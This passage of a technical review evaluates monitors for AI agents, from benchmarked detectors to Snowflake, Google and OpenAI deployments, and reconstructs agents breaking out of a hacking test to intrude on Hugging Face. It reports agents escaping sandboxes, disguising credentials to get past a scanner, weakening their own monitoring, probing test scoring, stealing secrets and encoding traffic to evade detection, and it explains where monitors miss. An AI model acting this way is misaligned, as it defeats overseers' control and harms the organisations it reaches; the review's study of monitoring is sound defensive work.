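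The test of MI9 provides little evidence that it works. A language model wrote logs for 1,033 imaginary scenarios, of which 671 (65%) involved an attack or other misbehaviour. A language model also calculated the scores. MI9's reported detection rate is 99.81%, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. No agent used a real tool, and the paper reports no delay or cost. It acknowledges that the system still needs testing in live use.

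The paper also reports a "false positive rate" of 0.0121%, but it defines this as the share of alarms that were false (one minus precision), which would rise sharply if harmful cases were rare. With fewer than 8,000 alarms, even one false alarm would put the rate above 0.0121%, so the paper may have mislabelled the fraction 0.0121, or 1.21%, as a percentage.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge behaviour without learned sequences or procedures. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compares 22 models in this role on 3,010 annotated cases. As noted earlier, monitors that missed fewer incidents on this benchmark raised more false alarms. The models also differed widely in quality, so one model's result is weak evidence of how another will perform.

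The researchers built a set of 153,581 examples and used it to give a small model extra training. The model improved at detecting the kinds of misbehaviour it had trained on but did poorly on others, especially specification gaming. In a cloud account, an agent asked to stop the memory alerts on prod-api could game the specification by switching the alerts off. Each step may look like normal administration, so a judge has to understand the purpose of the task to see the problem.

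Omissions are also hard to detect. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of coding agents by Feng and colleagues in which the agents failed to do something required more often than they did something forbidden. Ready-made models had a recall of at most 49% on the benchmark's coding and terminal tasks.

AgentSentinel, which Hu and colleagues developed in 2025, gives a language model more evidence. According to *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, by Zhang, Yang and Xu, it first applies rules, then has a model examine sensitive tool calls together with the task and operating system records. This combination could reveal, for example, that an apparently harmless script had opened a file of passwords. To limit the cost, AgentSentinel reuses earlier decisions and sets a budget for the model's reviews. Reusing a decision is safe only if the circumstances are the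 same, because a restart may be right for one task but wrong for another.

### Using rules to choose what a model reviews

Zhang, Yang and Xu tested the two-stage system described earlier, in which a rule-based gate selects pending actions and a language model reviews them before they run. The gate has two kinds of rule: one matches a single action, such as a shell command that contains certain words, and the other matches a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending data out.

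When a rule applies, the model receives the task, the agent's recent records and a description of the rule. It classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the agent after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, then blocks the pending action and terminates the agent.

People don't write the rules by hand. Another language model starts with a single broad rule, studies the monitor's mistakes on a set of practice runs, and proposes new rules and new instructions for the reviewer. The system accepts a proposal if it increases the score

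$$J=\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}-0.1\times\frac{C}{C_0}$$

where $C$ is the average number of tokens per run and $C_0$ is the number for the original version. This score gives a percentage point of recall the same value as a percentage point of false positives. That is reasonable when half the runs are harmful. But with 10 harmful sessions among 100,000, one point of recall is worth one extra detection every ten days, while one point of false positives costs 1,000 false alarms a day.

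The test used recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark in which agents do office tasks with a shell, files, a browser and a chat program, and some simulated colleagues press them to do unsafe things. The final test had 149 runs on tasks that were not used to tune the system. Of these runs, 81 (54%) were harmful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the reviewer.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
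|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but lowered recall by nearly 9 percentage points. The full review caught ten harmful runs that the gated version missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the benchmark records by element number, so the gate's input didn't show what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the model reviewed the relevant actions but rated them too mildly to flag the run.

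Part of the recall comes from the safety filter of the reviewing model's provider, which sometimes refused to process a trace. Zhang, Yang and Xu counted each refusal as an alarm, and 14 of the tuned gate's 59 detections depended on this alone. Without them, recall could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently" triggered the filter, and removing that word ended the refusal. Treating refusals as alarms is cautious, but it means that the monitor's performance could change whenever the provider adjusts its filter.

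The false-positive rate was also unstable. It was 7.5% on the runs used for tuning, 24.2% on a second set and 5.9% on the final test. The second set shared many tasks with the tuning runs, so one might have expected a lower rate there than on the final test. The final test had only 68 harmless runs, so its 4 false alarms are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 14%.

Zhang, Yang and Xu also simulated two multi-agent systems. In one, an outside attacker tried to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed. The monitor caught all 20 attacks and flagged none of the 20 harmless runs. The harmless runs were easy, however, because they included hardly any legitimate sensitive operations. In the second system's harmless runs, the gate selected nothing for review, so those runs did not test the reviewer.

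### How much depends on the records

Better records can improve detection more than a better judge can. Shah and Kathrotia tested this by changing what the monitor could read. They recorded information whenever an agent's software moved it, for example from a web page to the prompt or from the prompt to long-term memory. The records included its source, the approvals in force and how many times the agent had used each approval.

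One controlled test used 240 agent trajectories, half of them harmless and the rest containing six kinds of inserted fault. In one kind, the agent reused an old approval after its software had returned to an earlier state. In another, the software shortened a long conversation and dropped one of the user's restrictions.

| Records and checks | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
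| Standard records of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Detailed records, fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% |
| Detailed records, fixed and model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% |

The standard records produced many false alarms because they didn't preserve approvals, so legitimate privileged actions looked unauthorised. Median times for the fixed checks ranged from 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, excluding the model-based checks. Records averaged about 524 bytes each.

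The comparison favours the detailed records because Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that such records should reveal. It shows that a monitor can find these faults when it has the right data, but not how often they occur or what share of all misbehaviour they make up. Even with no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.5%.

### From test results to real monitoring

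The table compares the tests by their share of harmful cases and what the researchers measured. It omits AutoMonitor-Bench and AgentSentinel because they have no comparable figures here.

| Detector | Harmful share of test cases | Recall | False-positive rate | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, two best models | 50% | 93–97% | 3–8% | Not reported |
| AgentArmor | 17–28% of attacked runs | 85–93% | 2–8% | A language model reads the history before each action |
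| MI9 | 65% | 99.8% | Defined differently | Not reported |
| Gate with model review | 54% | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 tokens a run, delay not measured |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full records | 50% | 98.3% | 0% | 12.5–81.6 microseconds for each fixed check |

All these shares are far higher than an organisation would expect in normal work. The tuned gate had a precision of 94% in its test, with 59 true alarms and 4 false ones. Among 100,000 sessions with 10 harmful ones, the same recall and false-positive rate would give

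$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.728\times10}{0.728\times10+0.0588\times99{,}990}\approx0.12\%$$

or about one true alarm in 800. Because the system terminates every agent it flags, it would also stop nearly 5,900 harmless sessions a day. An organisation could instead send the alarms to an analyst, but would then lose the main advantage of checking actions before they run. The reviews would use about 1.5 billion tokens a day if the average per run stayed the same.

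The real false-positive rate could be higher still, because researchers often remove ambiguous cases. Zhang, Yang and Xu kept only the runs to which two separate checks gave the same label, safe or unsafe, and left out those in which an agent attempted something harmful but didn't finish. Excluding these runs makes the labels more reliable, but a monitor in use has to judge unclear cases too.

Some tests are also too small to support their headline results. In an end-to-end test, *SentinelAgent* (2026), which checks how agents pass tasks and permissions to one another, caught all 5 attack steps, blocked none of 23 harmless ones and added a median delay of 1.86 milliseconds per step. By the usual 95% confidence limits, however, its true recall could be as low as 55% and its false-positive rate as high as about 13%.

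Most of the researchers designed the attacks or knew them in advance, which probably makes the results look better than they would against new attacks. TraceAegis's test traces came from the same simple workflows as its training traces. Shah and Kathrotia cite research finding that a fixed set of rules catches a high share of attacks only when the attacks fall into a few recurring patterns. Agents determined to avoid detection can also lower detection rates.

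Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2025), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers and also warned that journals and conferences favour positive results, which may lead readers to overestimate how well detectors work. They scored the papers from 0 to 5 on several qualities. Real-world applicability had the lowest average, at 2.9, compared with 4.1 for how clearly the papers described the threat. Weaknesses in agents' actions, such as the misuse of tools, matter most for cloud monitoring, but only 4.7% of the papers dealt mainly with them.

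The test runs were short as well. Harmless traces in the TraceAegis tests averaged about five tool calls for the hospital agent and nine for the purchasing agent. In the test by Zhang, Yang and Xu, a full review examined about eight actions per run. If a monitor wrongly flagged 5.9% of eight-action runs, and its errors were independent, it would flag nearly 80% of harmless sessions with 200 actions. Real errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower that figure. But a rule that flags a session after three suspicious verdicts would raise it, because a long session has more chances to reach three.

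Long sessions also cause problems that don't appear in short tests. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the agent's software often replaces the older part with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries kept only 17% of the user's restrictions on average. An agent told not to restart anything could therefore lose that instruction after a few hours. A monitor that reads only recent records would lose it too, unless it stores the original task separately, as the system by Zhang, Yang and Xu does.

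Replaying recorded runs can't show whether a monitor would have stopped the harm in time. Zhang, Yang and Xu counted a benchmark run as detected if the reviewer flagged it at any point, even after the harmful action. If the alarm depended on three suspicious verdicts, the first two actions would already have taken place. Their two simulations are more informative about timing, because the monitor flagged the attack at the harmful action. They didn't measure how much delay the reviews added, but at the 4 seconds per judgement quoted earlier for a language model, 2.33 reviews would add about 9 seconds to a run.

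A recorded benchmark also gives the monitor a complete trace immediately, whereas cloud records can arrive minutes late or lack fields that a rule needs. AIOpsLab, a test environment for agents that manage cloud services, could help researchers study these conditions. It runs small services, introduces faults and exports the resulting telemetry. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using it to test monitors. None of the results in the table come from agents that administer a cloud account. The detectors also need the agent's own trace or a gateway that carries its calls, so they would not detect an intruder's agent that uses stolen credentials to call the control plane directly.

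## What monitors in use have reported

Few companies have published results from monitors that read their agents' everyday work. The most detailed figures come from Snowflake, a cloud data company, which found that 92% of the sessions its detector flagged were legitimate. Such reports have an advantage over controlled tests because they cover real work, without harmful sessions artificially making up half the sample. But companies mostly examine flagged sessions, so they seldom learn what their monitors miss.

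### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake built a detector that puts a session's requests, tool calls and results in order and judges them as a whole. It splits long sessions into overlapping pieces and sends selected ones to a second stage for a verdict. Software first removes sensitive data. If a final scan still finds some, the detector records the session as a failure without reading it. It also records a failure when the model returns an error or a garbled answer. This is good practice, because treating unreadable sessions as harmless would hide some of the detector's misses.

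Snowflake designed the detector mainly to catch people who use agents for cyber attacks, and warns that it is not a general detector of agents that exceed their tasks. The confirmed cases nevertheless included both. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from a fixed snapshot of the company's internal data:

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
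| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision is therefore 21/610, or about 3.4%. If all 28 undecided sessions turned out to be harmful, it would rise to 8.0%. At ten minutes per session, the review would have taken 102 hours, or almost five hours for each confirmed case. The 21 confirmed cases do not all represent actual harm, because some were attempts that another control had already blocked.

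Most of the false alarms came from security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, telemetry analysis, and code for improving performance. These tasks use the same techniques as an attack. Snowflake concluded that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context, such as who had asked for the work and whether they had permission.

These figures can't give the detector's recall, because Snowflake reviewed only flagged sessions. If the detector missed 2 sessions, its recall would be 91%, but if it missed 200, its recall would be about 10%. The false-positive rate is also unknown, because Snowflake doesn't give the total number of sessions in the snapshot. The 561 false alarms would be 5.6% of 10,000 harmless sessions but only 0.06% of a million. Snowflake cautions that these results don't measure accuracy in production.

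The same post mentions "98.2% accuracy" and a typical response time of under a second for a faster type of model, but does not describe a test. Accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. If 1% of sessions were harmful, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

### Using permissions to clear false alarms

Snowflake later described a two-stage system called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection (DAAD). A small model screens every trajectory, and a larger reasoning model examines the ones it flags. The larger model also receives some of the missing context, such as the person's role and the limits of any security testing they have permission to do. Both models return a decision, the evidence for it, a short explanation and a confidence score.

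In one of Snowflake's examples, an agent goes beyond approved diagnostics during a service outage and tries to break into another system. Its commands might match those of an authorised security test. The second model could distinguish the two cases because it would have access to the agent's assigned task, which was only to diagnose the outage.

Snowflake tried DAAD on about 6,000 sessions from staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Over three weeks, DAAD found potentially risky activity by every tester, but raised no alerts after taking their permissions into account. This suggests that context can remove many false alarms. It doesn't show that DAAD would notice a tester who did something they weren't permitted to do, since Snowflake doesn't report that anyone did. A system that automatically cleared all testers would have produced the same result, and would also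 have cleared an attacker who had hijacked a tester's agent.

A second trial covered about 12,000 trajectories from engineers, and DAAD flagged three people. In one case, an agent had gone beyond its task and terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled a search for machines on a network. One real case out of three is a much better ratio than 21 out of 610, but with only three cases, the true precision could be anywhere from about 1% to 90%. The trials also used different units, with Snowflake counting people in this one and sessions in the other.

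Snowflake made some attempt to find harmful traces that DAAD had missed. Three reasoning models independently read every trace, including those DAAD had judged harmless, and people reviewed the traces on which the models disagreed. This is a better check than reviewing only alarms, but Snowflake doesn't report how many missed cases it found. People also wouldn't have reviewed a harmful trace that all three models wrongly cleared, which is a real possibility because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

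Snowflake now uses DAAD on about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags less than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. One analyst could review these within six hours at ten minutes each. The false-positive rate is at most about 0.2%, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. Most of the detectors in the controlled tests had false-positive rates of 2% to 8%.

Even so, at a flag rate of 0.2%, the organisation in the earlier example would get 200 alarms a day, of which at most 10 could be real. Snowflake hasn't published how many of its own daily flags are real. A monitor can also have a low flag rate because it misses what it should flag, so a low rate is good only if recall is high.

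### Google's search for unusual sessions

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection begins with statistics. Google's threat detection for agents, covered earlier, mostly looks for known steps in an attack. This newer service looks for departures from an agent's role, misuse of tools, endless loops and runaway consumption. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic for unusual sessions.
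2. A language model reads those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation.
3. If a case needs closer examination, the service analyses individual tool calls and their arguments.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives Google's example of an agent with a tool for listing a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting from a different point in the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. None of the calls fails or breaks an explicit rule. The system's first layer flags the session because its calls are numerous and similar. The second analyses the conversation and identifies systematic copying of the catalogue.

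The service reports this as resource exhaustion, with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user and restricting bulk access to the inventory. But an employee doing an annual stock check might make the same requests. Google hasn't published how often findings with a stated probability of 95% are correct, and Snowflake's experience with model confidence is a reason for caution.

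The language model reads only the sessions that the first layer finds unusual. This saves money, but no model assesses the purpose of harmful behaviour unless that behaviour looks statistically unusual.

The analysis also runs after the agent acts, so it doesn't slow the agent down. Google calls it "near real-time" but gives no figure for the delay. At one call a second, an agent copying a catalogue of 5,000 items in batches of 100 would finish in under a minute. Customers can program their agents to check for findings and refuse further tool calls when the severity and probability are high enough. That could end a long session early, but it can't undo copying already done.

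The service is in private preview, so customers have to apply to use it. It covers only agents that run on Google's hosting service, use Google's development kit for Python and keep their logs in the United States. The logs must include the text of prompts and responses. Google automatically lists eligible agents as "monitored agents", but doesn't analyse their logs until the customer enables each one. An administrator could easily think all the listed agents were already being monitored.

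Google has published no recall or false-positive rate for the service. One of its engineers told Help Net Security that customers will eventually be able to write their own detectors and test them on past traffic. A customer who knew which past sessions were harmful could then measure both rates, at least for those detectors.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI has monitored agents on a much larger scale. *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI*, from the Mexican news outlet Entrelíneas, summarises a system that OpenAI described in early 2026. A reasoning model read the actions and written reasoning of internal coding agents within 30 minutes after each interaction ended, and rated the severity of any misbehaviour. In its first five months, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts that people had to review,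 and none triggered an alert at the highest level.

That is about seven alerts a day, or at most about one per 10,000 trajectories, which a small team could easily handle. Entrelíneas doesn't report how many of the 1,000 alerts reviewers confirmed, so the monitor's precision is unknown. The absence of top-level alerts could mean that no agent did anything very serious, or that the monitor missed serious cases or rated them too low.

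The 30-minute period began when an interaction ended, so if an agent did something harmful at the start of a three-hour interaction, the review could come more than three hours later. A system like this can help a company learn about misbehaviour but can't interrupt it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes why the company built a monitor for its AI agents. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, although the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness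 in the sandbox that was supposed to isolate it, then posted the results on GitHub.

In another case, a scanner blocked one of the model's actions because it contained a credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and stated in its reasoning and in its messages to the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner. The scanner checked only one action at a time, but a monitor reading the whole trace would have had plain evidence of the model's purpose.

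OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the agent's entire trajectory as it works. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user knows the task and can recognise a false alarm quickly, but also wants the work finished and may be inclined to let the agent carry on.

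OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. It gives no counts, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The comparison is also less exact because the model didn't always misbehave in the same way during the replay.

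Some of the missed cases also seem more serious than their rating. In one, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to its user's other machines. It also tried, without a good reason, to log in to machines belonging to other OpenAI employees, but failed. A security team that saw those attempts in an ordinary cloud account might well suspect an intruder. In another case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. If OpenAI rated these cases by their results, the ratings are a poor guide to how the agent would behave with wider access.

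OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards over the following weeks. It describes the first version of the monitor as deliberately conservative and mentions further work to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The monitor evidently raised some false alarms, but OpenAI doesn't report how many.

Later reports from OpenAI raise doubts about how long such monitors will keep working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI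 disclosed in October that two internal agents had weakened their monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and it gave neither case its highest severity rating.

Astra also received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. That may be true, but if Astra reveals less in its reasoning, part of the difference could come from the monitor missing more of its misbehaviour.

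### What organisations do after an alert

Most organisations don't automatically stop an agent that exceeds its task. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Of the respondents, 11% said they automatically block out-of-scope actions, 38% said they require human approval for them, and 24% said they require them to be logged. The press release doesn't give the answers of the remaining 27%.

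Requiring approval prevents harm only if software holds the action until someone decides. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a summary of the full report, states that 59% of organisations monitor their agents periodically. Their wait until the next check could be much longer than any log delay.

The survey also found that 68% of respondents had high confidence in their view of the agents in their organisation, although 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year. A monitor can't flag the sessions of an agent that isn't connected to it, and its miss rate won't include those sessions. Token Security, which sells security products for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, which is a reason to treat the alarming figures with some care, although the figures showing confidence came from the same respondents.

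A survey by Abnormal AI, another security vendor, contains similar contradictions. It covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*, and 87% said their organisation had put baselines mostly or fully into operation. Yet Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) reports that nearly half said they were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents. About 72% thought they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by software identities than by people, but 76% had baselines for users' sign-ins, compared with roughly half for agents.

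Just over half of the respondents typically needed at least four hours to investigate and repair an anomaly after detecting it. This covers all anomalies, including those that don't involve agents, and teams may contain a problem well before they finish repairs. An agent left uncontained for four hours would take 240 more actions at one a minute, or 14,400 at one a second. Investigations can also fail for lack of records. The security chief of a software company described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. In such a case, a team may see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it.

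### Published measurements and advertised abilities

Security companies advertise much faster responses than these surveys suggest. Sysdig claims that its AI Defense product blocks forbidden actions before they run, and kills the process if one gets through. According to Help Net Security, the product also considers what a credential gives access to, so it treats reading a test system's key as noise but reading the key that administers production as an incident. This is a sensible way to rank alarms, but Sysdig's announcement doesn't say what share of harmful actions the product blocks or what share of legitimate work it interrupts. CrowdStrike advertises a way for security teams to kill rogue agents (PYMNTS, *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*), but this shortens the response delay only after a person or another system has correctly identified the agent as rogue.

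The operators' own reports contain more numbers, but none contains enough to calculate both recall and the false-positive rate:

| Monitor | Work covered | Flagged | Confirmed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake's first detector | Not stated | 610 sessions reviewed | 21 | Not studied |
| DAAD, trial with engineers | About 12,000 trajectories | 3 people | 1 | Studied, result not stated |
| DAAD, daily use | About 18,000 trajectories a day | Under 0.2% | Not stated | Not stated |
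| Google's Agent Anomaly Detection | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's early 2026 monitor | Tens of millions of trajectories in five months | About 1,000 conversations | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's monitor for long tasks | A small set of replays | No count | No count | Some, all rated low severity |

Outsiders can't check most of these figures because the traces contain private code and business data, which companies have good reason not to publish. Each company also chooses the sessions, defines what counts as harmful and decides which cases meet that definition. Another reviewer might have confirmed 10 of Snowflake's 610 sessions, or 60. All three companies sell AI products or services, so they may be less willing to publish poor results.

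One of the events left public evidence. OpenAI quickly closed the model's unauthorised submission on GitHub, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and several later record entries cite it. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the model posted its work there, but not how many similar attempts the company's monitors caught or missed.

An auditor with access to the traces could estimate recall by reading a random sample of the sessions that the monitor didn't flag. This takes a lot of work when harm is rare. The auditor would have to read about 30,000 sessions without finding a harmful one to be reasonably confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged sessions were harmful. Planting known harmful sessions among the real ones would take much less work, but would measure recall only for the kinds of harm the auditor thought to plant. Snowflake, Google and OpenAI don't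 report an outside audit of either kind for the monitors in the table.

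## The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion as a test of monitoring

OpenAI's staff noticed its agents breaking their restrictions three times before the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, 2026. Hugging Face's security tools also picked up signs of the intrusion, but the company did not cut off access until July 13. Both companies have published timelines, and outside researchers have studied the agents' written reasoning. This evidence helps show whether the agents were too fast for the monitors or people had enough warning and didn't act on it.

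### From a hacking test to an intrusion

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company switched off its usual safety filters to measure the models' full abilities and relied on isolation to contain the agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network, and many of them shared one credential for it.

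Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model had solved 198 of the 898 in OpenAI's own tests. Agents that got stuck often looked for another way to pass. They began leaving one another messages in Artifactory and found ways to reach the internet through it. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The agents went far beyond their task, reaching Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's view that they were trying to steal the test solutions. Outside investigators later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

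OpenAI was running the agents, so it had their messages, tool calls and written reasoning. Hugging Face was dealing with intruders who used stolen credentials, and at first it had only the traces they left on its systems.

### The warnings at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent posted the first request for help on Artifactory on May 12. On May 26, agents used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around this time, a team at OpenAI noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI's report doesn't describe any response.

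Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory on June 26. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep. Responders correctly traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the run.

OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the test. Snowflake's reviewers found that security work caused many false alarms for much the same reason. A message board between supposedly isolated agents was harder to explain as part of the test, because no task called for one.

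The agents stayed active in Artifactory for another week, until the volume of their activity crashed it late on July 4. The crash led to an alert on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and set up a new copy without the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

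OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, and by that afternoon they had built a new message board. OpenAI's report lists no further alert until July 19, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

The July 19 alert concerned unusual identity-related API calls linked to Artifactory, and came from attacks on OpenAI's own systems. In one run, agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials. Revoking the earlier credentials on July 5 could not have prevented this, because anyone with the key could create more.

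The monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03. By 14:43, agents had stolen more credentials and were using them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. The agents gained control of a host machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert, and deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages.

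| Date | Warning | Response | Time from the first Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Staff see the message board and forbidden internet access | None described | 46 days before |
| June 27 | Alert about a port sweep | Staff identify the cause and let the run continue | 14 days before |
| July 5 | Alert after Artifactory crashes | Staff rebuild Artifactory and pause evaluations until July 7 | 6 days before |
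| July 19 | Alert about unusual identity-related calls | Staff begin stopping the runs after 5 hours 34 minutes | 8 days after |

OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face intrusion almost by accident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

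### What Hugging Face detected, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort through security telemetry. No single signal exposed the intrusion, but the system connected several. This is encouraging evidence for combining weak signals. SANS, a security training company, describes these signals as low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation.

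A later account, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) by the IT company noze, is less favourable. It summarises the detailed report that Hugging Face published on July 27. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but the alerts did not receive a high enough priority and nobody connected them while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if the system connected the signals only near the end.

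Neither account gives the time of the first signal or the time when someone was first paged. This is a serious gap, because without those times nobody outside the company can separate the detection delay from the response delay. The limits of the whole period are clearer:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first breach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server reveals internal data to the agents | 0 | OpenAI |
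| July 11, 05:04 | Agents share working production credentials on the message board | 26 min | OpenAI |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server | 11 h 29 min | OpenAI |
| July 11, 19:53 | Agents gain full control of one machine | 15 h 15 min | noze |
| July 11, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrative access to several clusters | 18 h 5 min | noze |
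| July 13, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | 44 h 12 min | OpenAI |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face has cut access | 57 h 36 min | noze |

OpenAI's report states that the agents took "under 13 hours" to get from running code on one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that run software together. According to the times in noze's account, they had the first administrative credential after about six and a half hours.

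Hugging Face probably cut access shortly before the final record. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a less reliable secondary account, puts the last commands at 13:37 and reports that access had been cut by 14:14.

July 11 was a Saturday. After the intrusion, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem. OpenAI's three monitoring alerts also came at weekends, although OpenAI doesn't mention this as a cause of delay in its report.

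### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face later recovered more than 17,000 events from a log of the attackers' actions. It used language-model agents to put them in order, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the company claims it could "match the adversary's speed". That claim applies to the investigation, which is much easier to speed up than detection because investigators already know that an attack has happened.

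Commercial language models refused to analyse the intrusion logs for Hugging Face because the logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The outside researchers who studied the incident at OpenAI had a similar problem until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without those filters. An organisation that plans to use a language model as a monitor or investigator therefore needs to check beforehand that the model will analyse evidence of an attack.

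Ordinary searches missed some of the evidence in the logs because the agents encoded much of their traffic, which they sent through legitimate public services. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. A detector that looked for known keys or suspicious web addresses would have missed most of this activity.

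### How fast the agents worked

noze reproduces the daily counts from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company's own technical timeline. The averages below cover only the part of each day between the first and last recorded actions of the whole incident.

| Day | Recovered actions | Average per minute | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | 2.9 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up communications |
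| July 10 | 1,135 | 0.8 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | 5.3 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| July 12 | 3,892 | 2.7 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| July 13 | 1,130 | 1.3 | Copying data and trying to keep access |

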